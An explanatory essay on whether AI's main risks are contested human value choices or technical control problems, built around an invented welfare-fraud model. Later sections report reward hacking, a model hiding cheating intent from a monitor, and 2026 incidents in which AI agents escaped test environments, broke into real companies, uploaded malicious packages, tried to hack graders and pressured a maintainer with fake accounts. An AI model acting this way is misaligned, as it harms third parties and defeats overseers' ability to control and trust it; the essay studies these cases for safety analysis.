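# Are the main risks of AI human value choices or technical hazards?

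## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that once needed a human mind, such as reading medical scans, scoring loan applications, writing software or holding a conversation. People who study the harm these systems can do disagree about where the worst of it comes from. Some trace it to human choices about what fairness and justice are, what to give up for them, and how much of a decision to leave to a machine. Others trace it to the unsolved engineering problem of making a powerful AI system reliably do what anyone intends. A third group doubts that the choices and the engineering can be separated.

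The view that the main risks of AI are human value choices combines three claims, and a person can hold one without the others. The first is that somebody has to decide what fairness is before engineers can build a fair system, and thoughtful people disagree about it. The second is that a fairer or safer system may take longer to build, earn less money or catch fewer criminals, and somebody decides how much of that loss to accept. The third is that having a person check a machine's decisions is slower and more expensive than letting the machine decide alone, so somebody has to decide how much efficiency to give up for the check.

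Domino and Weedon (2026) make a recent version of the claim in *Who Is AI Risk For?*. They write that much of the current discussion treats risk as an objective property of AI models, when in fact people chose which risks to name, measure and address. The United Nations Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, is more hopeful. It says that people's decisions about designing and deploying AI, not the technology itself, will shape the future. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) reports an objection from Juan Grigera, who studies technological change at King's College London. Grigera likes the message but distrusts its use of "we". A worker dismissed by an algorithm, for example, had no part in the choice. So the claim about "human choices" can be true even if only a few people made those choices.

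### The claim in 2020

Many internet specialists were making this case before chatbots became widely used. Rainie, Anderson and Vogels (2021), in *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*, reported on a canvassing that Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran with Elon University in July 2020. The organisers asked more than 10,000 people whether, by 2030, most AI systems in use would "employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good". Of the 602 who replied, 68% said no and 32% said yes.

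In the written answers, Leslie Daigle, a longtime leader in the organisations that build the internet, said the worry about AI's ethical use had "everything to do with people". Cliff Lynch, director of the Coalition for Networked Information, wrote, "The problems here are people and organizations, not code!" Sam Adams, an AI researcher who had spent 24 years at IBM, asked, "Whose ethics? Who decides and then who agrees to comply?" and thought no technical advance would ever fully remove the difficulty. Peter Levine, a professor of citizenship at Tufts University, thought engineers could build ethical safeguards into AI, but that companies and governments have little incentive to do so. That objection would hold even if everyone agreed on what fairness means.

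The canvassing is weak evidence about who is right. The sample was not random, since people chose whether to take part, and 77% of those who gave their details lived in North America. Only 9% described themselves mainly as technology developers or administrators, while 37% were professors or teachers. A bigger problem is that the question asked whether AI would serve the public good and left the reasons to the comments, so a "no" could come from distrust of companies or of software. Pew Research Center also printed a reply from Vint Cerf, one of the internet's pioneers, who expected a good-faith effort but doubted it would work, because "our ability to predict various kinds of failures and their consequences is limited". Paul Epping, a speaker on technological change, said the biggest concern was the control problem, which is how to keep AI systems under human control.

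Some of the boldest statements also assumed that AI is a tool. David Karger, a computer scientist at MIT, expected systems in 2030 still to do what their users told them, so he thought the important question was whether the users would behave well. If that premise holds, the danger lies with the users, but the technical camp disputes it. Lynch was writing about the prediction software of the day. General-purpose AI seemed very far off to Lynch in 2020, but in the same answer Lynch called research on keeping a superintelligence from exterminating humanity "extremely useful, important and valid".

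### One fraud model, two kinds of failure

An invented case shows the difference between a bad choice and a faulty machine more clearly than the real systems of this kind that governments have run, because their failures had several causes at once.

Suppose a welfare office pays housing benefit to 100,000 households, and 1,000 of them break the rules. Staff train a model on past fraud cases. The model gives each household a score from 0 to 100, and the office stops payments to every household that scores above 80, then sends each one a letter asking for an explanation.

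A **technical hazard** is a danger that arises because a system does not do what its makers or users intended, whatever their values. Suppose the programmer who wrote the income check assumed that every wage record covers one month, but some employers file once a quarter. The software treats three months' pay as one month's, so 600 honest households appear to earn three times what they declared, and their rent money stops. The minister, the fraud officers and the claimants all agree that this is a mistake, and correcting a line of code fixes it without anyone having to change their mind.

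With the bug fixed, the model works as the office intended. The law of this imaginary country treats regular help from relatives as income. A claimant who never declared the £30 a week her mother sends for groceries has broken the rules, and the model flags her along with 400 others like her. Every record and score is correct. Many people would still leave these claimants alone. Others would reply that the budget is finite and that undeclared income leaves less money for someone else's rent. A more accurate model would only find more of these claimants. The office faces a **value choice**, a decision that facts alone do not settle, about which outcomes count as good, fair or worth the sacrifices they require.

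Setting the cutoff is also a value choice, though a less pure one. At 80, the repaired model stops payments to 2,500 households, of which 800 have broken the rules and 1,700 have not. At 90, it stops payments to 900, of which 500 have broken the rules and 400 have not. Raising the cutoff from 80 to 90 lowers the false positive rate, the share of innocent households that the model wrongly flags, from 1.7% to 0.4%. It also raises the false negative rate, the share of rule-breakers that the model misses, from 20% to 50%. The higher cutoff spares 1,300 innocent households but leaves 300 more rule-breakers receiving payments, and the office has to decide whether that tradeoff is worth making.

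The office could also have an official read each file before any payment stops. At an hour each, 2,500 files would take one official about a year and a half, and some fraud would continue in the meantime. But an official would probably have noticed the quarterly wage records within a day, and might have let the grocery money go.

### How the distinction maps onto alignment

AI researchers draw a similar line. They use *alignment* to mean the work of making an AI system act as people intend, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides this work into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles are right to encode.

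Gabriel argued that technical work alone cannot settle the normative part, and considered the ways engineers might try. Many advanced systems learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, a number that a formula assigns to their behaviour. Engineers who write that formula themselves have to pick the goals. They can instead have the system learn the formula from examples of human behaviour or from human feedback, but then someone must choose whose behaviour to learn from and justify the choice. The welfare office made this choice without noticing when it trained its system on past fraud cases, because the system then learned from the officers who had decided which cases to pursue.

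The division has become standard and describes how researchers work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of papers from AI safety and AI ethics, found that the two fields overlap most directly on value alignment and rarely combine their work on technical robustness. Gabriel also held that the two parts constrain each other, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats them as interdependent.

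The division should be used with caution to sort risks, because it covers less ground than the claim about human choices. Both of Gabriel's parts concern what a system aims at. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the split assumes alignment will follow once people have found the correct values and specified them correctly, and that it leaves out the institutions on which success also depends. For example, the welfare office's decision to stop payments before anyone reads the file is a value choice, but it is not part of the model's aims.

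The word "alignment" is the other difficulty. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects conflicting definitions from the research literature. Some researchers mean that a system acts in accordance with human values, while others mean that it serves the goals its designers had in mind. On the designers' definition, the model that cuts off the woman with the grocery money is aligned, and her case remains a value choice. On the human-values definition, the model may be badly misaligned, and her case starts to look like an alignment failure for engineers to fix.

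### A test for sorting harms

A counterfactual test helps separate technical hazards from harms that come from human value choices. It asks whether better engineering would have prevented the harm if everyone's values had stayed the same, and whether different values would have prevented it if the engineering had stayed the same.

| Harm in the welfare office | Better engineering, same values | Different values, same engineering |
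|---|---|---|
| Software reads quarterly pay as monthly | Averts it | Averts it only if the office pays for someone to check each file |
| The law treats grocery money as income | Does not avert it, and may find more cases | Averts it |
| 1,700 innocent households score above the cutoff | Reduces the number | Reduces the number, but more rule-breakers go free |

Only the grocery money fits clearly into one category. Either of two remedies would help the innocent households above the cutoff, so it makes little sense to look for a single cause. Even the bug is not purely technical, because nobody tested the software on quarterly records, perhaps for lack of budget. But almost any bug can eventually be traced back to a decision about money, which makes the human-choices view look stronger than it is.

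A sensible place to stop tracing the causes of a failure is to ask whether a fix existed. If engineers knew how to prevent the failure but the office would not pay for the fix, the refusal was a value choice. If nobody knew how to prevent it at any price, the hazard was technical. Switching on a system with a known and unfixable flaw is still a choice about how much risk to accept, but that choice does not remove the flaw.

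### Four meanings of "main risk"

Much of the quarrel survives because people mean different things by "main". There are at least four questions they might be answering:

- What causes the most harm now?
- What could cause the most harm?
- What is hardest to solve?
- What remains once the engineering succeeds?

Domino and Weedon are asking about present harm. Their article appeared after two weeks of warnings from the heads of leading AI companies, and it complains that imagined future catastrophes had crowded out attention to what AI is already doing to people and their rights. Records of actual cases are enough to answer their question, at least roughly. Those records are much less useful for judging what could cause the most harm, because they don't cover catastrophes that haven't happened. Evidence about those has to come from experiments and from arguments about how more capable systems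 will behave. Somebody could consistently believe that most harm today comes from bad choices and that the largest possible harm would come from a system nobody can control.

The hardest problem is not necessarily the most dangerous one. Karger, in the 2020 canvassing, doubted that faster computers would help with ethical AI, since the key challenge is to understand ethics, which people have argued about for thousands of years. Chris Savage, a specialist in technology law, agreed that "we don't know what 'doing it right' means in the first place". They may well be right that this is the hardest problem, but societies have lived with unsettled quarrels about justice for all that time, though often badly. An easier engineering problem could do more damage if the systems arrive before the solution. The engineering may also have no end point. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*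 (2026) treats alignment as a challenge that keeps changing with its surroundings and that researchers cannot solve once and for all.

Asking what risks remain once the engineering succeeds nearly determines the answer, because any risk left after removing every engineering failure must come from something else, such as a bad aim, a greedy owner or an unjust law. The size of that remaining risk is open to argument. The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the engineering ever fully succeeds, which is that rare failures add up at scale. A system that makes a billion decisions a day and errs once in a million errs a thousand times a day.

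Even in the welfare office example, the four questions have different answers. The most harm now falls on the 1,700 innocent households above the cutoff, and either better software or a more lenient office would help them. The grocery money is the hardest issue to settle, and it would remain even if the software were perfect. The worst outcome would probably come from the wage bug, if every other benefits office in the country bought the program before anyone noticed the error.

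## The case that the main risks are value choices

People who trace most of AI's danger to human choices rarely set out their reasoning in full. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Every system that people deploy embodies an objective, a weighting of errors and a distribution of burdens.
2. Reasonable people disagree about what those should be.
3. No technical fact settles the disagreement.
4. So a system that works flawlessly can still wrong people.
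5. Such wrongs are the larger part of the risk from AI.

The first four steps are strong, though each needs some trimming. The fifth doesn't follow from them.

### Choices inside the software

People can weight errors without writing the weights down, as the imaginary welfare office does when it chooses a cutoff. Suppose the office counts each rule-breaker it misses as a loss of 1, and each innocent household whose rent money it stops as a loss of *w*. At a cutoff of 80, the model misses 200 rule-breakers and wrongly stops 1,700 households' money, so the total loss is 200 + 1,700*w*. At 90, the total is 500 + 400*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 3/13, or about 0.23. An office that prefers 80 is acting as if stopping an innocent household's rent money mattered less than a quarter as much as missing one rule-breaker, even though its officials might be appalled to see that number.

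The right weighting of errors depends on what happens to people after the software gives its result. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), a critique of research on fair machine learning by people who had worked in the field, compares hiring with criminal justice. Software that wrongly rejects a résumé can end a good candidate's chances, while wrongly accepting one makes a little extra work for the employer. In a criminal court, wrongly labelling someone dangerous can keep that person in jail.

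Engineers make many other choices of this kind. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who advised on the European Union's AI Act, lists the learning method, the training data and when to consider the system good enough to release. She describes all three as design decisions, even though a computer finds the patterns in the data.

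This step is nearly always true, so it is weak evidence that much depends on the choice. A spelling checker also weights errors, but its mistakes don't leave anyone unable to pay rent.

The claim about disagreement is less general. *Reasonable disagreement* is moral disagreement that persists among informed people arguing in good faith, and it is common in criminal sentencing. Selbst and colleagues cite seven rationales for punishment, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A score for how likely someone is to reoffend serves only one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets. Judges who see that score in every file may come to favour that rationale because it has a number attached.

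Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes fairness disputes like this one from the dispute over whether vaccines cause autism. In the vaccine dispute, one side has the facts wrong, whereas people can know all the facts and still disagree about fairness. But Goodman also grants that some answers are obviously wrong, such as giving all the jobs to men. Likewise, nobody at the welfare office defended the wage bug. So the argument covers only the harms that people disagree about and leaves out many others.

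### Parity and the single score

Facts can change minds about values. If most of the households that lost their payments won them back on appeal, the lower cutoff would save little money and lose some of its supporters. But the office cannot work out from facts about the model how many innocent households it may put through that ordeal to catch one more rule-breaker. Selbst and colleagues similarly argue that some mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and that people cannot choose between them using mathematics alone.

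Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reasons do not settle some choices, even for a person who knows everything relevant. If so, engineers could not always find a correct moral answer, even with better tools. Chang says that two options are *on a par* when people can compare them, yet neither is better and they are not equally good. *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (Chang 2021) gives the example of agonising between two careers.

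Goodman sets out Chang's main argument with a choice of dessert:

- A diner tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet, and finds neither tastier than the other.
- The diner finds the pie tastier with whipped cream than without.
- The diner still doesn't find the pie with cream tastier than the sorbet.

If the pie and the sorbet had been equal, the cream would have made one better than the other. It didn't, so they were not equal. But neither was better, so some fourth relation must hold between them.

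Scoring the desserts creates a problem for AI. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Since neither dessert is tastier, both must get the same score, say 7. Cream improves the pie, so the pie with cream gets a higher score, say 7.1. That score is also higher than the sorbet's, but the diner doesn't find the pie with cream tastier than the sorbet. No other choice of numbers avoids the contradiction. Machine learning relies on an *objective function*, a formula that expresses how well a system is doing as a single number. If parity exists, no such formula can represent the diner's judgement. Scoring sweetness and texture separately doesn't help if the system then adds the scores together.

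The same thing can happen in the welfare office. Suppose the minister finds neither cutoff better, and the staff record this by setting *w* at exactly 3/13. Then, with better records, the office can catch ten more rule-breakers at the 90 cutoff without stopping payments to any additional innocent household. Under the formula, 90 is now the better cutoff. The minister, who was weighing 1,300 innocent households against 300 rule-breakers, is probably as torn as before.

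Parity also makes it harder for machines to learn values by watching people. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has proposed building machines that start out uncertain about human values and learn them from human behaviour. On the standard theory of rational choice, an observer who sees the diner choose pie over sorbet can infer that the diner thinks the pie is at least as good. If the two are on a par, that inference fails. Chang adds that people sometimes create their values by committing to an option. Someone who gives up fancy meals to make full use of an artistic talent may have settled how much money matters only by making that choice, so a machine could not have learned it beforehand.

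It is doubtful how far this argument applies to public decisions. The dessert example works because nobody knows better than the diner how the sorbet tastes, so ignorance can't explain why the choice is hard. Nobody has that authority over what is fair to other people, and a minister who feels torn may not have thought hard enough. Goodman also concludes too quickly that because definitions of fairness conflict, they are on a par. Two goals can conflict even when one matters more, as when a surgeon can't save both a patient's leg and the patient's life.

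Software can handle parity by keeping two scores separate, reporting that neither option is better, and leaving the decision to a person. Chang wants AI to be designed to allow for parity, and Goodman accepts that engineers can build in a definition of fairness once people have committed to one. But those people can't then claim that the formula found the best option for them.

The argument about value choices does not depend on parity. Two officials might each rank every possible cutoff from best to worst and still disagree, and no measurement of the model would show whose ranking to use.

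### How a working system can wrong people

In computer science, *abstraction* means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Selbst and colleagues argue that researchers make an "abstraction error" when they treat fairness as a property of software, because fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as a labour market or a court.

Selbst and colleagues imagine a risk-scoring tool that comes with a guarantee that if a court uses certain thresholds, racial disparity in its treatment of defendants will stay below a set percentage. The guarantee holds only if judges follow the scores. If they follow them for some defendants and overrule them for others, the disparity can exceed the limit even though the software works as described. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap and describe four others. Designers may move a tool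 to a setting it doesn't suit, mistake a formula for the full meaning of fairness, overlook how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, or fail to ask whether to build it at all.

The critique still applies. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) extends it to AI safety research, which it describes as considering knock-on effects only "in a narrowly formal manner". *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) still finds that formal definitions reduce fairness to something engineers can verify in the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly concludes from the study of catastrophes such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe.

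But these examples are weaker evidence about values than they seem. They show that harm can come from how people and machines interact, which is different from harm caused by a contested choice. Nobody wanted the reactor accidents, and everyone involved in the court example might agree that the disparity was bad.

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, has better examples. Even if face recognition worked equally well on everyone, there would still be a question of whether anyone should use it, given people's right to privacy. Tasioulas thinks that replacing a human judge with a less biased machine to sentence criminals would still sacrifice something important, because the machine is not a fellow citizen and nobody can hold it accountable. Cancer diagnosis seems different, since patients may care about little besides accuracy.

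If informed people can reasonably disagree about whether a machine judge wrongs a defendant, it is hard to insist that the defendant has been wronged. Still, fixing one definition of a contested idea in code means picking a side, and Selbst and colleagues hold that doing so without a transparent process violates democratic ideals. Defendants could complain about that even if the machine's designers turned out to be right about punishment.

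### Moral disagreement or power

Complaints about process are partly about who decides, and some critics think that is the main problem. In their view, the values are clear enough, but the wrong people are choosing. These critics can argue that the people who set a system's objective seldom bear its burdens, without claiming that reasonable people disagree about values.

Tasioulas quotes a well-known slogan for this view from Kate Crawford, founder of the AI Now Institute: "focus less on ethics and more on power". He replies that Crawford judges power by the standards of equality, justice and democracy, which either are ethical values or need ethical values to defend them. He is right, but this does little to weaken the power version of the view, because its supporters can admit that they rely on values, provided some values are clear enough to act on.

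One way to tell the two versions apart is to imagine that benefit claimants ran the welfare office. If they quickly agreed to ignore a mother's grocery money, the old rule survived because claimants had no say. But they might well disagree. Some would have no relatives to help them and might resent a rule that let better-supported families keep the same benefit. Putting claimants in charge would then not settle the dispute, and the office would need a fair way to do so.

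The *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) leans towards the power version. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House science office. They wrote that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. The United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the newest models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda behind this spending could not answer critical questions. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises these as questions about how to hold AI companies accountable and govern the technology. Lazar and Nelson concluded that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a technology together with the people and organisations around it, could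 limit AI's dangers.

That conclusion is more modest than the five-step argument's. Lazar and Nelson say that engineering is not enough, which could be true even if engineering were half of the problem or more. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records that Lazar later helped organise a meeting between AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability, so he and Nelson were probably not calling for the technical work to be abandoned.

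Domino and Weedon argue that the lists of AI risks published by companies and academics are not neutral, because institutions build them for their own purposes, such as satisfying regulators. A list organised around the AI system tends to direct attention to technical safeguards, and when people locate the risk inside the model, they leave the laboratories and their experts to manage it. Questions about rights and remedies then become the lowest priority.

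*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, put survival first. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, put growth first. The Distributed AI Research Institute wanted technology to serve marginalised communities and distribute power more equally. One text from each camp is weak evidence, but it fits the claim that accounts of AI risk usually come with a view of what a good society would be.

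Domino and Weedon make a good case that values determine which AI risks get attention and money, but they would need a separate argument to show that most of the risks come from values. Similarly, a health ministry's choice of which diseases to count may leave people with an uncounted disease untreated, but it doesn't cause the disease.

### What AI adds to ordinary politics

A sceptic could say that this argument describes politics and has little to do with AI, since tax codes and speed limits also trade one group's losses against another's. Bryson would agree with much of that. InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026) reports a talk in which Bryson said, "There are no discrete ethical matters for AI", because AI is now part of how people do everything. Bryson therefore wants companies to answer for AI as they do for other products,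 and auditors to check from their records whether they followed good practice. Auditors need not explain every connection in a neural network, just as they inspect a firm's books without examining its accountants' brains. Bryson (2025) calls the EU's AI Act, which requires such records, rock-solid legislation.

AI most obviously adds scale. Bryson says digital tools can make harmful actions faster and more efficient, even when they were built for good purposes. One example in the InfoQ interview is a network of public cameras that looks for people such as terrorists and kidnapped children, and only when a judge has approved the search. Bryson asks how anyone would know that the operators kept to approved searches, and how hard it would be to take over the network for another purpose. Without the cameras, a government that wanted to follow its critics would need thousands of officers, and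 some might refuse or talk to a journalist.

AI can also force people to be precise where vagueness was useful. Legislators often settle a disagreement with a loose phrase and leave the courts to interpret it. US employment regulators have a guideline that a hiring test deserves scrutiny if one group passes it at less than 80% of the rate of another. Selbst and colleagues explain that, in law, a result below that threshold only starts the argument. The employer can reply that the test is relevant to the job, and the applicant can point to an equally effective, less discriminatory test that the employer refused to use. Researchers who turned the guideline into a mathematical measure of bias kept the threshold but left out these arguments.

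That point was stronger in 2019 than it is now. People no longer have to be precise, because a chatbot will answer instructions as vague as any statute. But something in its training then determines what "fair" means in each case, and this choice is hidden and often not one that anybody has deliberately made.

Hidden choices were common before chatbots. Selbst and colleagues point out that designers often settle by accident on what a system will predict, based on which data they can get. Courts record missed hearings, so designers can build a tool that predicts them, though a missed hearing may mainly indicate poverty. A judge who reads the score sees none of this. Bryson fairly replies that software can log who built a system, with what data and after which tests, in more detail than anyone would tolerate on paper. A court can at least read a welfare office's cutoff of 80, which it could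 not do with a fraud officer's hunch.

Lawmakers could expose many of the hidden choices by requiring records. They would find it harder to undo the effects of scale, because people usually buy these systems for their speed.

### From some of the risk to most of it

The claim that value choices are the larger part of AI risk needs evidence about the size of the harms, and the earlier steps of the argument contain none. They establish only that there are harms engineering cannot remove. Suppose a doctor showed that every hospital makes contested choices about whom to treat first, that no medical fact settles them, and that even a perfectly run hospital would have to make them. This would not show that those choices kill more patients than infections do, because somebody would have to count the deaths to find that out.

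Records of past harms can supply some of that evidence, at least for the present. Domino and Weedon's point about measurement is a difficulty here, since someone decides what to record. But technical failures can go unrecorded too, so the point doesn't favour their side in particular.

Domino and Weedon discuss two incidents from 2026. In June, Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the US government soon issued an export-control directive that led the company to suspend access. Officials cited a possible *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that could unlock offensive hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government eventually lifted the restrictions. Domino and Weedon object that the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence, while the public discussion was entirely about what the models could do. The incident supports their argument,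 because how much proof a government needs before it shuts down a product is a political question, even if the danger it fears is technical.

The other incident supports their argument less well. A few weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get data for cheating on a test. Domino and Weedon emphasise the human decisions involved. An independent investigation described several design choices that contributed, and one of OpenAI's own teams had already noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May. Some of those choices look careless, but nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to break into another company's systems, and staff with quite different politics would not have wanted it either.

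The incident also weakens an argument in Bryson's *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society* (2019). Some writers had worried that a chess-playing robot might learn to shoot the people who switch it off at night, because being off stops it improving. Bryson called the example ludicrous because designers decide what a system can do, and nobody had ever made a chess program with information about resources beyond the board. But OpenAI's models acted outside their assigned task. They were general-purpose systems, and designers don't list in advance everything such systems can represent or attempt. The incident doesn't undermine Bryson's view that the company should answer for the damage, but being responsible for a failure doesn't mean the company was able to prevent it.

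The best support for the final step is the harm that obedient systems could do. In the same work, Bryson writes that AI makes it "spectacularly easy" to identify and isolate a targeted group, and describes governments that have killed or imprisoned their own citizens. A system that found every dissident in a country would be working as intended. On this view, better engineering could make things worse by giving a cruel government a more reliable tool.

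A reader commenting on *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, a post on the Alignment Forum, takes the opposing view. The reader argues that if nobody solves the technical problem, more and more people will learn a profitable way to build powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) recommends judging efforts to prevent harm on their merits instead of drawing arbitrary distinctions between them, which is sensible when each side can describe a catastrophe. But comparing these two catastrophes requires an estimate of how controllable future systems will be, which a theory of justice can't provide.

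## The case that the main risks are technical

People who think the main risks are technical base most of their case on the expectation that powerful AI systems will be hard to control. If nobody can reliably give such a system a chosen aim, the question of which aim to choose is secondary. A parliament could agree on what justice requires, write it down perfectly, and still get a system that does something else.

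Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest version of this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if it were built with anything like today's methods, whether its makers were kind or cruel. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well. They don't write its aims into it, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will try to do.

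The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a less certain version in an essay series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* His main worry is that engineers can't safely test the behaviour that matters most. They want to know that a system would turn down a chance to seize power before they give it one, but they can only watch it when it has no such chance and hope it behaves the same way when it does. If they are wrong, they may not get a second try. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

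We can sometimes be confident about how someone would act in a situation they have never faced. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. It is harder to be this confident about AI, for several reasons. Engineers often can't tell whether a system is behaving well even in a safe test, and when they can tell, they can't always get it to behave better. They can't test it in conditions that don't exist yet. The system may be acting to undermine the test, and engineers understand little of what goes on inside it.

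Values play a small part in this view. Carlsmith divides the job into four steps. The first three are to get a system to follow instructions on safe tasks, to make sure it isn't faking, and to get it to follow instructions on dangerous tasks too. The fourth is to write instructions that rule out rogue behaviour. He thinks this may be fairly easy, because sabotage or an attempted takeover would flagrantly break almost any reasonable instructions. This is probably the technical camp's best reply to the argument from reasonable disagreement. People disagree about criminal sentencing and grocery money, but they don't need a theory of justice to forbid a takeover. The reply only covers rogue behaviour, though, and a system that would never seize power could still cut off the woman with the grocery money.

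### How far second?

The choice of aim can matter less than the engineering, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Let *p* be the chance that a system ends up with the aim its makers chose. Suppose the outcome is worth 100 if that aim is good, 60 if it is mediocre, and 0 if the system pursues something nobody chose. Replacing the mediocre aim with the good one adds 40*p* to the expected value. Keeping the mediocre aim but raising *p* by ten percentage points adds 6, which is the larger gain when *p* is below 0.15.

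The better aim adds only 4 when *p* is 0.1, so the engineers should come first, but it adds 36 when *p* is 0.9, and then the philosophers should come first. The argument therefore depends on *p* being low and on an uncontrolled system being worse than one that reliably pursues a mediocre aim. If the makers are tyrants whose aim is worth −50, more reliable engineering makes things worse.

*p* is fairly high for most of what people ask of a chatbot today. The technical camp's claim is about systems powerful enough to do irreversible damage, and about whether they will arrive before the engineering improves.

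Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. One reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents acted as a swarm and also tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

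Amodei has a product to sell, and warning that it is immensely powerful can also advertise it, but he is asking for limits on his own industry. Most of his remedies are political, which shows that a person can think the danger is technical without expecting the remedy to be mainly technical. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states.

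### How a system comes to pursue something nobody chose

Suppose the imaginary welfare office replaces its scoring model with an AI *agent*, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. The agent reads each file, writes to the household and closes the case. The office trains it by trial and error, rewarding it for each case it closes that nobody later appeals.

The office wants correct decisions, but checking them takes a lot of work, so it rewards the agent for drawing few appeals instead. When the agent sends a letter to an old address, the household never sees it and doesn't appeal, so the agent earns its full reward. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, so the agent starts sending more letters to old addresses. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

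The office discovers the trick and hires lawyers to check every decision during training. The reward is now right, but the agent can still learn the wrong aim from it. Suppose every training file began with a fraud officer's note, and the note was always correct. An agent that decides each case properly would earn the same reward as one that agrees with the note. The difference would show up only when a careless officer joined the office and wrote notes that were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes. A taste for sugar helped people do that, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories to satisfy the same taste.

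Finally, the office tests the agent before using it, and the agent passes. It may pass only because the test files are simpler than real ones, or because it has learned to tell when someone is checking. Test scores can't distinguish an honest agent from one that misdirects letters only when nobody is checking. Punishing bad behaviour can make this worse, since it also rewards not getting caught. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues had a monitor read a model's written reasoning to catch it cheating at programming tasks. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intent.

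The welfare office could have avoided the first failure by paying for the lawyers at the start, so its reluctance to spend was partly to blame. The other two would have been harder to prevent with money, because its staff would have had to guess in advance which wrong lessons fitted the training files, or find a way to see inside the agent.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, which is normal for such tests.

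The four models did different things:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete copy. It stopped its attack as soon as it realised the mistake. When Anthropic re-ran the episode, though, the model usually carried on.
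- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it gained to get into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, so the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that its surroundings were real and ran it again. It acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish a task. In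 July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now thinks it too readily accepted the models' statements about their own beliefs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, using several models and deliberately giving them internet access. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5, which leaves one among the 79 that used other models. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.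 The attempt failed, and nobody was harmed.

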